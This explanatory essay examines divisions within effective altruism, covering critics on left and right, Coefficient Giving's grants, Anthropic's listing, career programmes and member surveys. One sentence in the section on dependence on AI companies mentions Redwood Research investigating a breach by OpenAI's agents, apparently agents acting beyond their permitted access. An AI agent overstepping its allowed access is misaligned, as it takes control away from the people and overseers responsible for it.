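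Gebru later joined the philosopher Émile Torres in tracing effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Some embarrassing facts support their account, including a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023. But a movement's intellectual origins are a poor guide to what its members believe today. Someone who donates to provide vitamin A to Nigerian children may never have read Bostrom, and only 46% of the movement accepted a strong form of longtermism in 2022.

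#### Torres's case against the movement

Torres, who once worked in existential risk research, goes further than most critics. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism a "dangerous cult" whose leaders preached modesty while enjoying luxury. Several of the claims are partly right:

| Torres's claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn to give | True |
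| Bankman-Fried worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for a year | It was a matter of weeks in late 2017 |
| Effective altruists lied about his modest lifestyle | Many repeated the story, but it is much harder to show that they knew it was false |
| MacAskill had $10 million to promote his book | A source at a publicity firm described this as a ceiling, so it may not have been spent |
| The movement secretly bought a castle for $18.5 million | Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, without announcing it |

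The purchase of Wytham Abbey wasn't much of a secret. *The New Yorker* mentioned it in August 2022, months before Torres posted about it. Torres also quotes the magazine as describing the purchase as an investment in recruiting "the next Sam Bankman-Fried", but the quotation is about the movement's recruitment spending in general, and it mentions thousands of dollars, far less than a manor house costs.

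Open Philanthropy, not Bankman-Fried, paid for the house. The buyers hoped that a permanent conference venue would be cheaper than renting. Many effective altruists thought from the start that the purchase was a mistake, and Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in 2024. Torres is right that the purchase looked terrible. With about the same money, GiveWell's top charities could have been expected to save more than 3,000 lives.

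Torres also argues that earning to give encourages people to forget their integrity as long as they donate enough. MacAskill did once defend taking jobs at morally dubious companies. 80,000 Hours has since advised against doing serious harm in a career, even for a greater good, and now promotes earning to give much less. But this advice was already public when Bankman-Fried was at his most famous, and leading effective altruists still held him up as an example.

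#### Is the movement funding itself?

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis calculates that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. Davis argues that much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people already in the same small community.

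Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had received "much more money than AI" for many years. This gives a very different impression from Davis's account, but Davis looks at one grantmaker and Robinson at the whole movement.

GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year, most of it to global health. Some of this may have come from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two organizations' figures could count the same money twice. Together they gave global health between $427 million and $577 million, about the same as Coefficient Giving's spending on long-term risks, which also includes pandemics. Robinson was probably right about earlier years, but in 2025 global health didn't have a large lead.

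Davis's word "increasingly" may soon stop being accurate. Coefficient Giving has committed an average of $1.75 billion a year to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028, more than eleven times what Davis counts for global health in 2025.

Davis also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. He says it isn't neglected, because Anthropic went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. But that figure reflects what investors expect to earn from selling AI, and is a poor measure of how much anyone spends on making it safe. He says it isn't tractable either, because nobody has a reliable plan for building safe AI. But malaria research was worth funding before anyone had a reliable cure. Tractability depends on whether more work would help, and Davis gives a better reason to doubt that when he notes that some safety research has mainly made AI more capable.

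His complaint about insiders is harder to dismiss. The most visible beneficiary of an AI safety fellowship is the fellow, while a bednet charity can point to children outside effective altruism who benefit directly. Funding insiders is still normal to some extent, since grants in any small field go to people who know each other, and cancer research money goes to cancer researchers. Funders could answer the criticism by publishing how many of their grants go to people with no previous connection to the movement.

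Davis's other example is Manifund, a platform for funding projects, which hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison ran Alameda, pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. People who have served a sentence need jobs, but an organisation that handles charitable donations was bound to attract criticism for hiring her. The hire also let Davis put a photograph of Ellison leaving court at the top of an article about the entire movement.

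### Criticism from the right

Gebru thinks effective altruists helped build dangerous AI companies, while Trump administration officials complain that the movement is trying to hold those companies back. Both have a point, because people from the movement have worked on AI at the leading companies and have also campaigned for rules to restrain them.

Technology investors had been hostile to effective altruism for several years. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he wasn't consistently candid with it. He returned within five days. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, and some investors blamed the movement for nearly wrecking a valuable company.

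The dispute reached the government in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. Forlini includes the remark in an account of the September attacks, but Hegseth seems to have made it during this earlier dispute.

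The attacks intensified in mid-September, after leading AI executives called for slower development. The Department of War posted its "Americanism" slogan. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" wanted regulations that could make America less competitive.

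Along with the insults, the administration argues that slowing down would let China win the AI race. That argument deserves an answer, and effective altruists disagree about what the answer is. But it is an argument about AI policy, and its strength doesn't depend on effective altruism. Calling caution about AI "effective altruism" makes it sound like a foreign creed and lets officials avoid arguing with the many voters who worry about AI and have never heard of the movement.

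Officials also exaggerate how closely the companies and the movement are connected. Dario Amodei was involved in effective altruism's early days but now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. These ties don't mean that effective altruists control what Anthropic does. Describing the company as part of the movement suits critics at both ends of the political spectrum. Torres, at the opposite end from the officials, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

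The campaign drew some criticism from the right. Calvert (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised officials for making flimsy accusations against a business and attacking it on social media. The article, *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, appeared in the same week as the slogan.

#### An easy target

Forlini suggests that the movement is a typical target for Trump partly because 70% of its members lean left. (The figure comes from Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, although Forlini credits the EA Forum, which only hosts the results.) Some members have also argued for open borders, which hostile commenters online can easily use against the movement.

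This probably made the attacks easier, but it doesn't explain their timing. Effective altruists were just as left-wing in 2019, when the first Trump administration showed no interest in them. The difference in 2026 was that people connected with the movement were influencing a policy the president cared about. A mostly conservative movement that wanted to slow down AI might have been called something other than un-American, but it would still have conflicted with the president's policy.

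The movement's structure also makes it slow to respond. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no leader was a good thing, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". When a reporter asks about effective altruism and AI, nobody is responsible for making sure the article also mentions the movement's work on malaria.

### Is a loud minority to blame?

Olvera argues that the public is judging effective altruism by its loudest members, the people who think AI has a better than even chance of killing everyone. This view is associated with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MacAskill found the book disappointing, and Olvera says that many people in AI safety prefer to discuss specific dangers, such as attacks on power grids. Olvera also suspects that some of these "doomers" privately believe the odds are lower but express certainty to spur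 people to act.

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, the same share as for global health. Olvera's essay is misleading if it leaves readers thinking that a few vocal people imposed AI on a movement that would rather discuss global health.

But someone can make AI a top priority without expecting doom. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million deaths in expectation, which is enough to justify a career spent reducing the risk. The survey's question about priorities doesn't distinguish people who put the risk at 5% from those who put it at 90%. So Olvera could be right that the most pessimistic are a minority, but the evidence is mainly conversations with people Olvera knows.

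In 2024, more than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Many people with moderate estimates of the risk apparently want the same drastic policies as the doomers. An official who opposes any slowdown has little reason to distinguish between the two groups.

Olvera admits that the quieter majority is partly responsible, because much of it said nothing while the administration and the media criticised the movement. People who advise governments on computer chips have good reasons to keep quiet, since they could lose access if they attract publicity, but their silence means that reporters can quote only the people who are willing to talk.

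### Have the attacks changed anything?

So far, nobody has shown that the September attacks affected donations, recruitment or public opinion. Robinson told AFP in November that the movement was "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in mid-October. He did not tell AFP how that compared with what attendance would have been without the attacks, and he has good reason to sound optimistic because he heads the organisation that runs the conference.

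Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll taken after the attacks can't show that they changed anyone's mind. The executives' own warnings were in the news at the same time, and the question was about AI, not effective altruists.

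Singer makes a similar leap when he contrasts Trump's poor approval ratings with majority support for effective altruism among people who know its ideas. Almost every American has an opinion of Trump, but perhaps 1% or 2% could have explained effective altruism in early 2025. Most of that small group already supported the movement before the attacks.

Donations are also hard to interpret. GiveWell expects to raise far more in 2026 than in 2025, but much of the increase comes from a few large funders whose plans have little to do with a post by the Department of War. A better measure would be the number of new small donors in the weeks before and after the slogan appeared, compared with the same weeks in earlier years.

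Rethink Priorities could test the effect on public opinion by repeating its 2025 survey. With 5,600 respondents and about 1.5% of adults aware of effective altruism, the margin of error would be roughly 0.3 percentage points, small enough to easily detect a doubling of awareness. Rethink Priorities could also read its standard description of the movement, which mentions poverty, factory farming and AI, to people who hadn't heard of it. In 2025, 57% of them responded positively and 7% negatively. Democrats were more positive than Republicans (67% to 50%).

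Republican support for the idea fell between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, more than a year before the attacks of September 2026. If support has fallen further since 2025, the attacks are an obvious possible cause, but the earlier decline may also have continued.

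## What keeps the camps together and what drives them apart

The camps within effective altruism share only a few institutions, mainly conferences, local groups, a giving pledge, an online forum and one very large funder. Career advice and training are increasingly divided by cause. Critics on the left and right nonetheless treat effective altruism as one body.

### Conferences, groups and the pledge

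The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, a series of conferences for people interested in any of the movement's causes. At one in New York in October 2025, Levov received a shirt saying that the world is awful, is better than it once was, and can still be much better. Malaria researchers and AI researchers could both agree with that message.

People at effective altruism conferences spend much of their time in one-to-one meetings, which help them find jobs, grants and colleagues. Local groups do something similar on a smaller scale. The Giving What We Can pledge mostly raises money. It asks members for a tenth of their income but lets them choose where it goes, so an engineer who works on AI safety can give the whole tenth to buy bednets. The EA Forum is especially useful to small causes, because someone writing about shrimp welfare can reach readers who came to read about other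 causes.

When Rethink Priorities asked members in 2020 what had most helped them have an impact, they most often chose personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. Members who had changed their mind or learned something important about their plans in the past year credited 80,000 Hours by far the most often, followed by personal contacts and books.

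Members therefore learn from one another. The answers don't show how often they learned from someone who favoured a different cause, but so many people probably wouldn't have moved from global poverty to AI safety if the camps had never talked.

Committed members get the most out of the shared institutions. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to credit personal contacts, groups, conferences and the Forum, while less engaged ones were more likely to credit GiveWell. This is probably because a donor can buy bednets without meeting anyone, but someone who wants to move into AI safety usually has to meet people. The long-term camp probably gains more recruits from the shared institutions, and the near-term camp gains donors.

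### How the largest funder divides its money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the strongest financial link between the camps. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives the total for people and farm animals.

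| Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| People and farm animals | 2025 | Over $400 million |
| Technical AI safety | 2024 | $46 million |
| Technical AI safety | 2025 | $157 million |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 2026 | $1 billion (committed) |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 2027–2028 | $3.5 billion (committed) |

Subtracting the money for people and farm animals leaves roughly $600 million for catastrophic risks and anything else.

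That balance is unlikely to last. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July 2026 it raised the figure to $1 billion, calling this a "one-off surge", and in November it committed $3.5 billion more, bringing the average to $1.5 billion a year from 2026 to 2028. Spending on long-term risks would have to rise about two and a half times to keep up.

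GiveWell is already spending faster. Its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants in the first half of 2026, almost as much as the $418 million GiveWell committed in all of 2025.

Reid explains that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have long wanted to give their money away sooner. They also expect other donors to put much more into global health in the next few years. If so, saving a life will cost more later, so it is better to spend now, which also gives charities time to hire staff and expand. Much of the new money will probably come from people who got rich from AI, so the AI boom is already increasing spending on global health, before most of those people have given anything.

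#### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving leaves the argument between the camps open and practises what it calls worldview diversification, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about values and evidence that favours one kind of giving. One might favour people alive today, another might give great weight to animals, and another to future generations.

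A hypothetical example shows why a funder might want this. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that hens matter enough to make cage-free campaigns 200 times as good as bednets, and a 90% chance that hens don't matter at all. Multiplying 10% by 200 gives cage-free campaigns an expected value of 20, against 1 for bednets. A funder that maximized expected value would spend everything on cage-free campaigns, even though it thinks hens probably don't matter.

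Under worldview diversification, a funder gives each plausible worldview a budget and looks for the best grants within it. This limits the damage if one worldview is badly wrong. It also makes the money go further, because the first few million dollars spent on a cause usually achieve more than the last few.

The weakness of this method is that somebody still has to set the budgets, and no formula determines how much to spend on hens or future generations. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". But the method does a lot to reduce conflict, because animal advocates can get funding without first convincing people who work on AI.

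#### The donors' limits

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, still provides most of the money, though other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Whether the couple is willing to fund a cause can therefore matter as much as the arguments for it.

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp, the moral status of digital minds, and some work to build the rationalist community. Moskovitz explained on the EA Forum that unusual grants used up his and Tuna's limited time, attention and reputation as well as their money.

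Good Ventures' cuts affected both camps. It kept funding chicken welfare and AI safety but dropped causes that were harder to explain to outsiders. The decision was understandable, since its two funders shouldn't have to defend every strange idea in the movement. But it is awkward for a movement that claims to look for neglected causes, since sounding odd is often why a cause is neglected.

### What Anthropic's listing could add

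Anthropic, whose founders and staff include many people with ties to effective altruism, went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Coefficient Giving would need almost two centuries to give away that much at its 2025 rate.

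Charities can't count on any of this yet. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders can change their minds and that their pledge would lose half its value if the share price halved. Anthropic matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, so an employee who gives $1 million might direct as much as $4 million, but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

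It is also unclear which causes will benefit. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that he and Dario Amodei discussed which charities could do the most good on a car journey when they were students. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that effective altruism favours both AI safety and global health. Groups working on global health and animal welfare already hope for a share. Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

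Suppose the founders gave away 5% of their pledge each year, or $5.6 billion, and divided it the way highly engaged members wanted to divide the movement's resources in 2024. Long-term causes would get about $2.2 billion, near-term work for people $1.7 billion and animals $1.5 billion. The $1.7 billion would be four times what GiveWell committed in 2025.

AI safety might struggle to spend its share. Coefficient Giving split $157 million for technical work in 2025 among more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. A single $62.6 million grant to the Malaria Consortium in 2026 will pay for more than 16 million nets. Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because its staff have limited time to find or create organisations worth funding.

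Malaria charities could therefore gain more from the AI boom than AI safety groups do, even if the donors worry more about AI. William MacAskill has suggested a reason this might change. Once AI systems can do an organisation's work, the organisation can buy as much of their labour as it can afford without recruiting anyone.

#### Dependence on AI companies

Money from AI shares could make people reluctant to criticise AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents and is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Much of the next round of funding for such work depends on the stock-market listings of the companies that Redwood and others are supposed to examine.

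Global health charities are becoming dependent on AI shares too. The Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets, announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive some of the proceeds from its funder's investments in AI and biosecurity, the long-term camp's main subjects. A fall in AI shares could now mean fewer nets in Congo. However, the charity has no role in regulating AI, so its dependence is more a financial risk than a conflict of interest.

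### Too close to stop it?

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to restrain them and too willing to let AI take over from humanity. Williams calls for "humanists" to take the lead instead. The article appeared on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. On the same site, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs.

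Everyone in this dispute worries about advanced AI, so it doesn't set one camp against the other. It doesn't follow party lines either, since a religious conservative and a socialist could both agree with Williams that humans should stay in charge.

There are good reasons to complain that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies. They have worked at the leading ones since the companies' early days, and the financial incentive to do so has grown. Coefficient Giving says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. Even an honest researcher with $5 million in unsold shares may find the arguments for banning superintelligence a little less convincing.

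People who take these jobs can reply that AI companies need safety staff, and that if everyone worried about AI refused to work there, the companies would be left with only people who don't share that worry. Some have also been willing to put their principles before the value of their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose a large part of his family's wealth to speak freely.

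One example doesn't show how most people would behave. Researchers could ask AI safety workers whether they support a pause, then compare the answers of those with and without AI shares who have similar jobs and views about the risk. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to want at least some AI safety groups to take no money from AI companies or their staff.

The complaint about handing over the future concerns values more than money. MacAskill wants effective altruists to work on the welfare of AI systems and on their economic and political rights. Taking those questions seriously doesn't commit anyone to replacing humanity. But some effective altruists think a future full of happy digital minds could be better than one full of humans, and someone who wants to keep humans in charge has good reason to argue with them.

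### Separate careers and training

80,000 Hours' decision in 2025 to concentrate on AI weakened one of the main institutions the camps share. Students who visit 80,000 Hours are now much less likely to come across careers in malaria control or animal advocacy, though they can still get broader advice from Probably Good, a smaller careers organisation.

If powerful AI could arrive by 2030, 80,000 Hours has a good reason to hurry. But hurrying will leave its staff with fewer chances to notice if another cause deserves more attention, and fewer colleagues who would tell them.

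AI safety has also built its own training programmes. The best-known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), grew out of a student side project that received its first grant from Coefficient Giving, for $250,000, in 2019. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Computer scientists can apply without having read Peter Singer or thought about global health.

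Many of the movement's leaders welcome this. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people who attended the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run the movement's main organisations. They strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who aren't effective altruists. They also favoured separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism at leading universities, and thought most outreach about AI shouldn't present the movement's ideas.

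Attendees were divided on whether to promote AI safety more than the movement's other ideas, and leaned slightly against it. Support had fallen by more than a point on a seven-point scale since 2023, though different people attended that year.

The leaders also said how they would divide the movement's resources. Their averages appear below beside those from the 2024 EA Survey.

| Category | Leaders | EA Survey respondents |
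|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | 45.2% | 35.0% |
| Near-term, human | 22.6% | 36.6% |
| Near-term, animal | 23.8% | 24.3% |

The two groups agree about animals, but the leaders want to move money from helping people today to reducing long-term risks. The share they would give to longtermist causes varied widely, from about 25% to 80%. They wanted larger shares for global health and farm animals than leaders had wanted in 2019, and about the same share for AI safety, so the leadership hasn't been steadily abandoning near-term causes.

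### Should the movement split?

In a 2025 memo for the same forum, MacAskill described two common attitudes to the rise of AI safety. Some people see effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade away, and they don't mind. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He noted that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses.

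A complete split would have some advantages. AI safety groups could recruit conservatives, trade unionists and anyone else worried about AI without having to defend shrimp welfare. Charities that work on malaria would no longer have to answer for calls to slow down AI. People who favour near-term causes wouldn't have to wonder whether the movement's leaders saw their work mainly as a way to attract future AI researchers.

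A split might not convince anyone that the two sides are separate, since Coefficient Giving would still fund both. The movement would also lose places where people compare causes. Many members now support both causes, but after a split, someone who joined a malaria club or an AI club at 19 might never hear the best case for the other.

Shared recruitment is also valuable, according to the people who do it. The leaders at the 2024 forum estimated that one new member with the potential of a typical junior hire was worth about $2 million to the community on average. Rethink Priorities warned that the leaders found such questions difficult. The leaders also had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

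MacAskill rejects both attitudes and proposes that effective altruists broaden their work on AI to include neglected problems such as AI-assisted coups, AI persuasion and the governance of space, while continuing their work on global health, animals and AI safety. He suggests, as a rough target, that 15% of members work mainly on causes outside the movement's traditional list, rising later to 30% or more. He argues that the neglected problems need people who will follow an unpopular argument and change their minds quickly.

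His plan would keep the movement from becoming a smaller copy of the AI safety field, but it might not reassure the near-term camp. Most of the new causes concern AI, and the list also includes outer space. Members who already think the movement talks too much about AI are unlikely to find that reassuring.

A partial separation seems better than a complete split or a merger. AI safety groups can recruit under their own name, as many already do, while conferences and funders continue to cover every cause. Little is lost this way, because anyone who wants to compare causes still can, without this being required of people who only want to work on AI.

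### What members are unhappy about

Members' satisfaction with the community has fallen since FTX collapsed, but disagreement over causes is only one of several reasons. Rethink Priorities analysed 398 responses to a follow-up survey run between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77 out of ten, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse.

About 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the past year, 29% had become more engaged and 31% reported no change. While 31% had stopped calling their projects "EA" but still promoted them, only 6% had permanently stopped promoting the movement's ideas or projects and under 3% had stopped donating, which suggests that many people had lost enthusiasm for the name more than for the ideas.

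Satisfaction was probably lower than the surveys showed, because people who have left the community rarely answer them. One reader noticed that ratings of three to five became more common between the two surveys but ratings of one or two did not, which suggests that the unhappiest people may have stopped responding.

Of the 398 respondents, 304 explained what they disliked, and could give several reasons.

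| Reason for dissatisfaction | Share calling it very important |
|---|---|
| Cause priorities | 22% |
| Leadership | 20% |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | 19% |
| Scandals | 18% |
| Too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism | 16% |

The last row mostly overlaps with the first, so adding them would count many people twice. People who complained about causes mostly said there was too much focus on AI. Among 38 people who criticised cause priorities without making this complaint, eight mentioned animals and four mentioned global poverty.

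The long-term camp seems more satisfied with the movement. In *EA Survey 2022*, people who prioritised longtermist causes more highly tended to be more satisfied with the community. The correlation was .25, so the two measures shared only about 6% of their variation. Engagement may explain part of this link, since highly engaged members tend to be happier with the community and to favour AI safety.

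In the 2020 survey, 540 members said what they personally disliked about effective altruism. They most often mentioned elitism, a lack of diversity, or a lack of interest in the movement's main causes. Only a handful mentioned politics directly. About twice as many of them found the movement too left-wing or "woke" as found it too capitalist, but the numbers are too small to give that ratio much weight.

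But politics can appear under other headings. In the later survey, 38% of those who gave reasons mentioned diversity or inclusion at some level of importance, more than any other reason. Almost all of them wanted more attention to these issues, while about 2% of those who gave reasons wanted less. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to mention diversity, cause priorities and the focus on AI, while men were more likely to mention scandals, leadership and poor reasoning. So some of the people who are unhappy about the focus on AI may also be unhappy about how the movement treats women and minorities.

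### Two arguments about race

An email Nick Bostrom wrote in the mid-1990s caused the first of two bitter disputes over social and political views. He had told a mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He offered the statement as an example of blunt speech that people would find offensive. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, he published the email himself with an apology.

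Bostrom repudiated the email and called it disgusting. But he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between racial groups, and left the question to people with more relevant knowledge. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and said that all people count equally.

Hardly anyone defended the email, so members argued mainly about the apology. Some thought that a person apologising for a racist claim should clearly reject it, and that failing to do so signalled to black members that they weren't welcome. Others thought that a scholar shouldn't have to give an opinion outside his field, and that the Centre had condemned him to protect its image. The argument followed the FTX scandal, and discussions about the community came to dominate the EA Forum so much that its staff moved them off the front page.

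The other dispute concerned Manifest, a conference about prediction markets held in Berkeley in June 2024. *The Guardian* reported that its speakers included several people known for their views on race and genetics. The most prominent was Richard Hanania, who had written for white nationalist websites under a pseudonym and later disavowed those articles. The organisers replied that they had invited speakers for their interest in forecasting and similar subjects, and that most had nothing to do with the controversy.

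Manifest wasn't an effective altruism conference, but many effective altruists attended it and argued about it on the EA Forum. Critics said that a few speakers with offensive views would attract more people who shared those views and drive away the people they insulted. Defenders said that people should be able to hear a speaker without endorsing everything the speaker had written.

#### How people divided

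Differences over cause don't explain either dispute well. Bostrom helped found the long-term camp, so if people had divided by cause, its members should have defended him. Yet a staff member at 80,000 Hours, which already ranked AI first, publicly criticised his apology. Manifest was about forecasting, which people use in both global health and AI safety.

Politics probably mattered more, since arguments about offensive speech and who deserves a platform divide left and right in many countries. But only about 3% of the movement was right of centre in 2022, so most of the people who defended Bostrom or Manifest can't have been conservatives. Many were presumably libertarians, or liberals who put free discussion above avoiding offence.

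The sides in the Manifest dispute correspond most closely to whether people belong to the rationalist community. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also runs the venue where the Manifest conference took place. Many rationalists think that people reason badly when they have to worry about how an idea sounds, while many other effective altruists think that a movement that claims to care about everyone equally should be more careful about whom it invites. The same difference appeared less clearly in the argument over Bostrom.

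This conclusion is based on what people chose to write online, and those who comment on such disputes may be unusually angry or argumentative. Rethink Priorities could check it by asking EA Survey respondents whether they approved of the Manifest invitations, then comparing the answers by cause, politics and LessWrong membership. If LessWrong members answered differently from non-members with the same politics and cause, the rationalist explanation would be much stronger.

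Funding has begun to separate the rationalists from the rest of the movement. Good Ventures stopped funding rationalist community building in 2024. Lightcone could then no longer rely on Open Philanthropy, which had been one of its largest funders, and asked its users for donations. Many of those users work on AI safety, which Good Ventures continued to fund.
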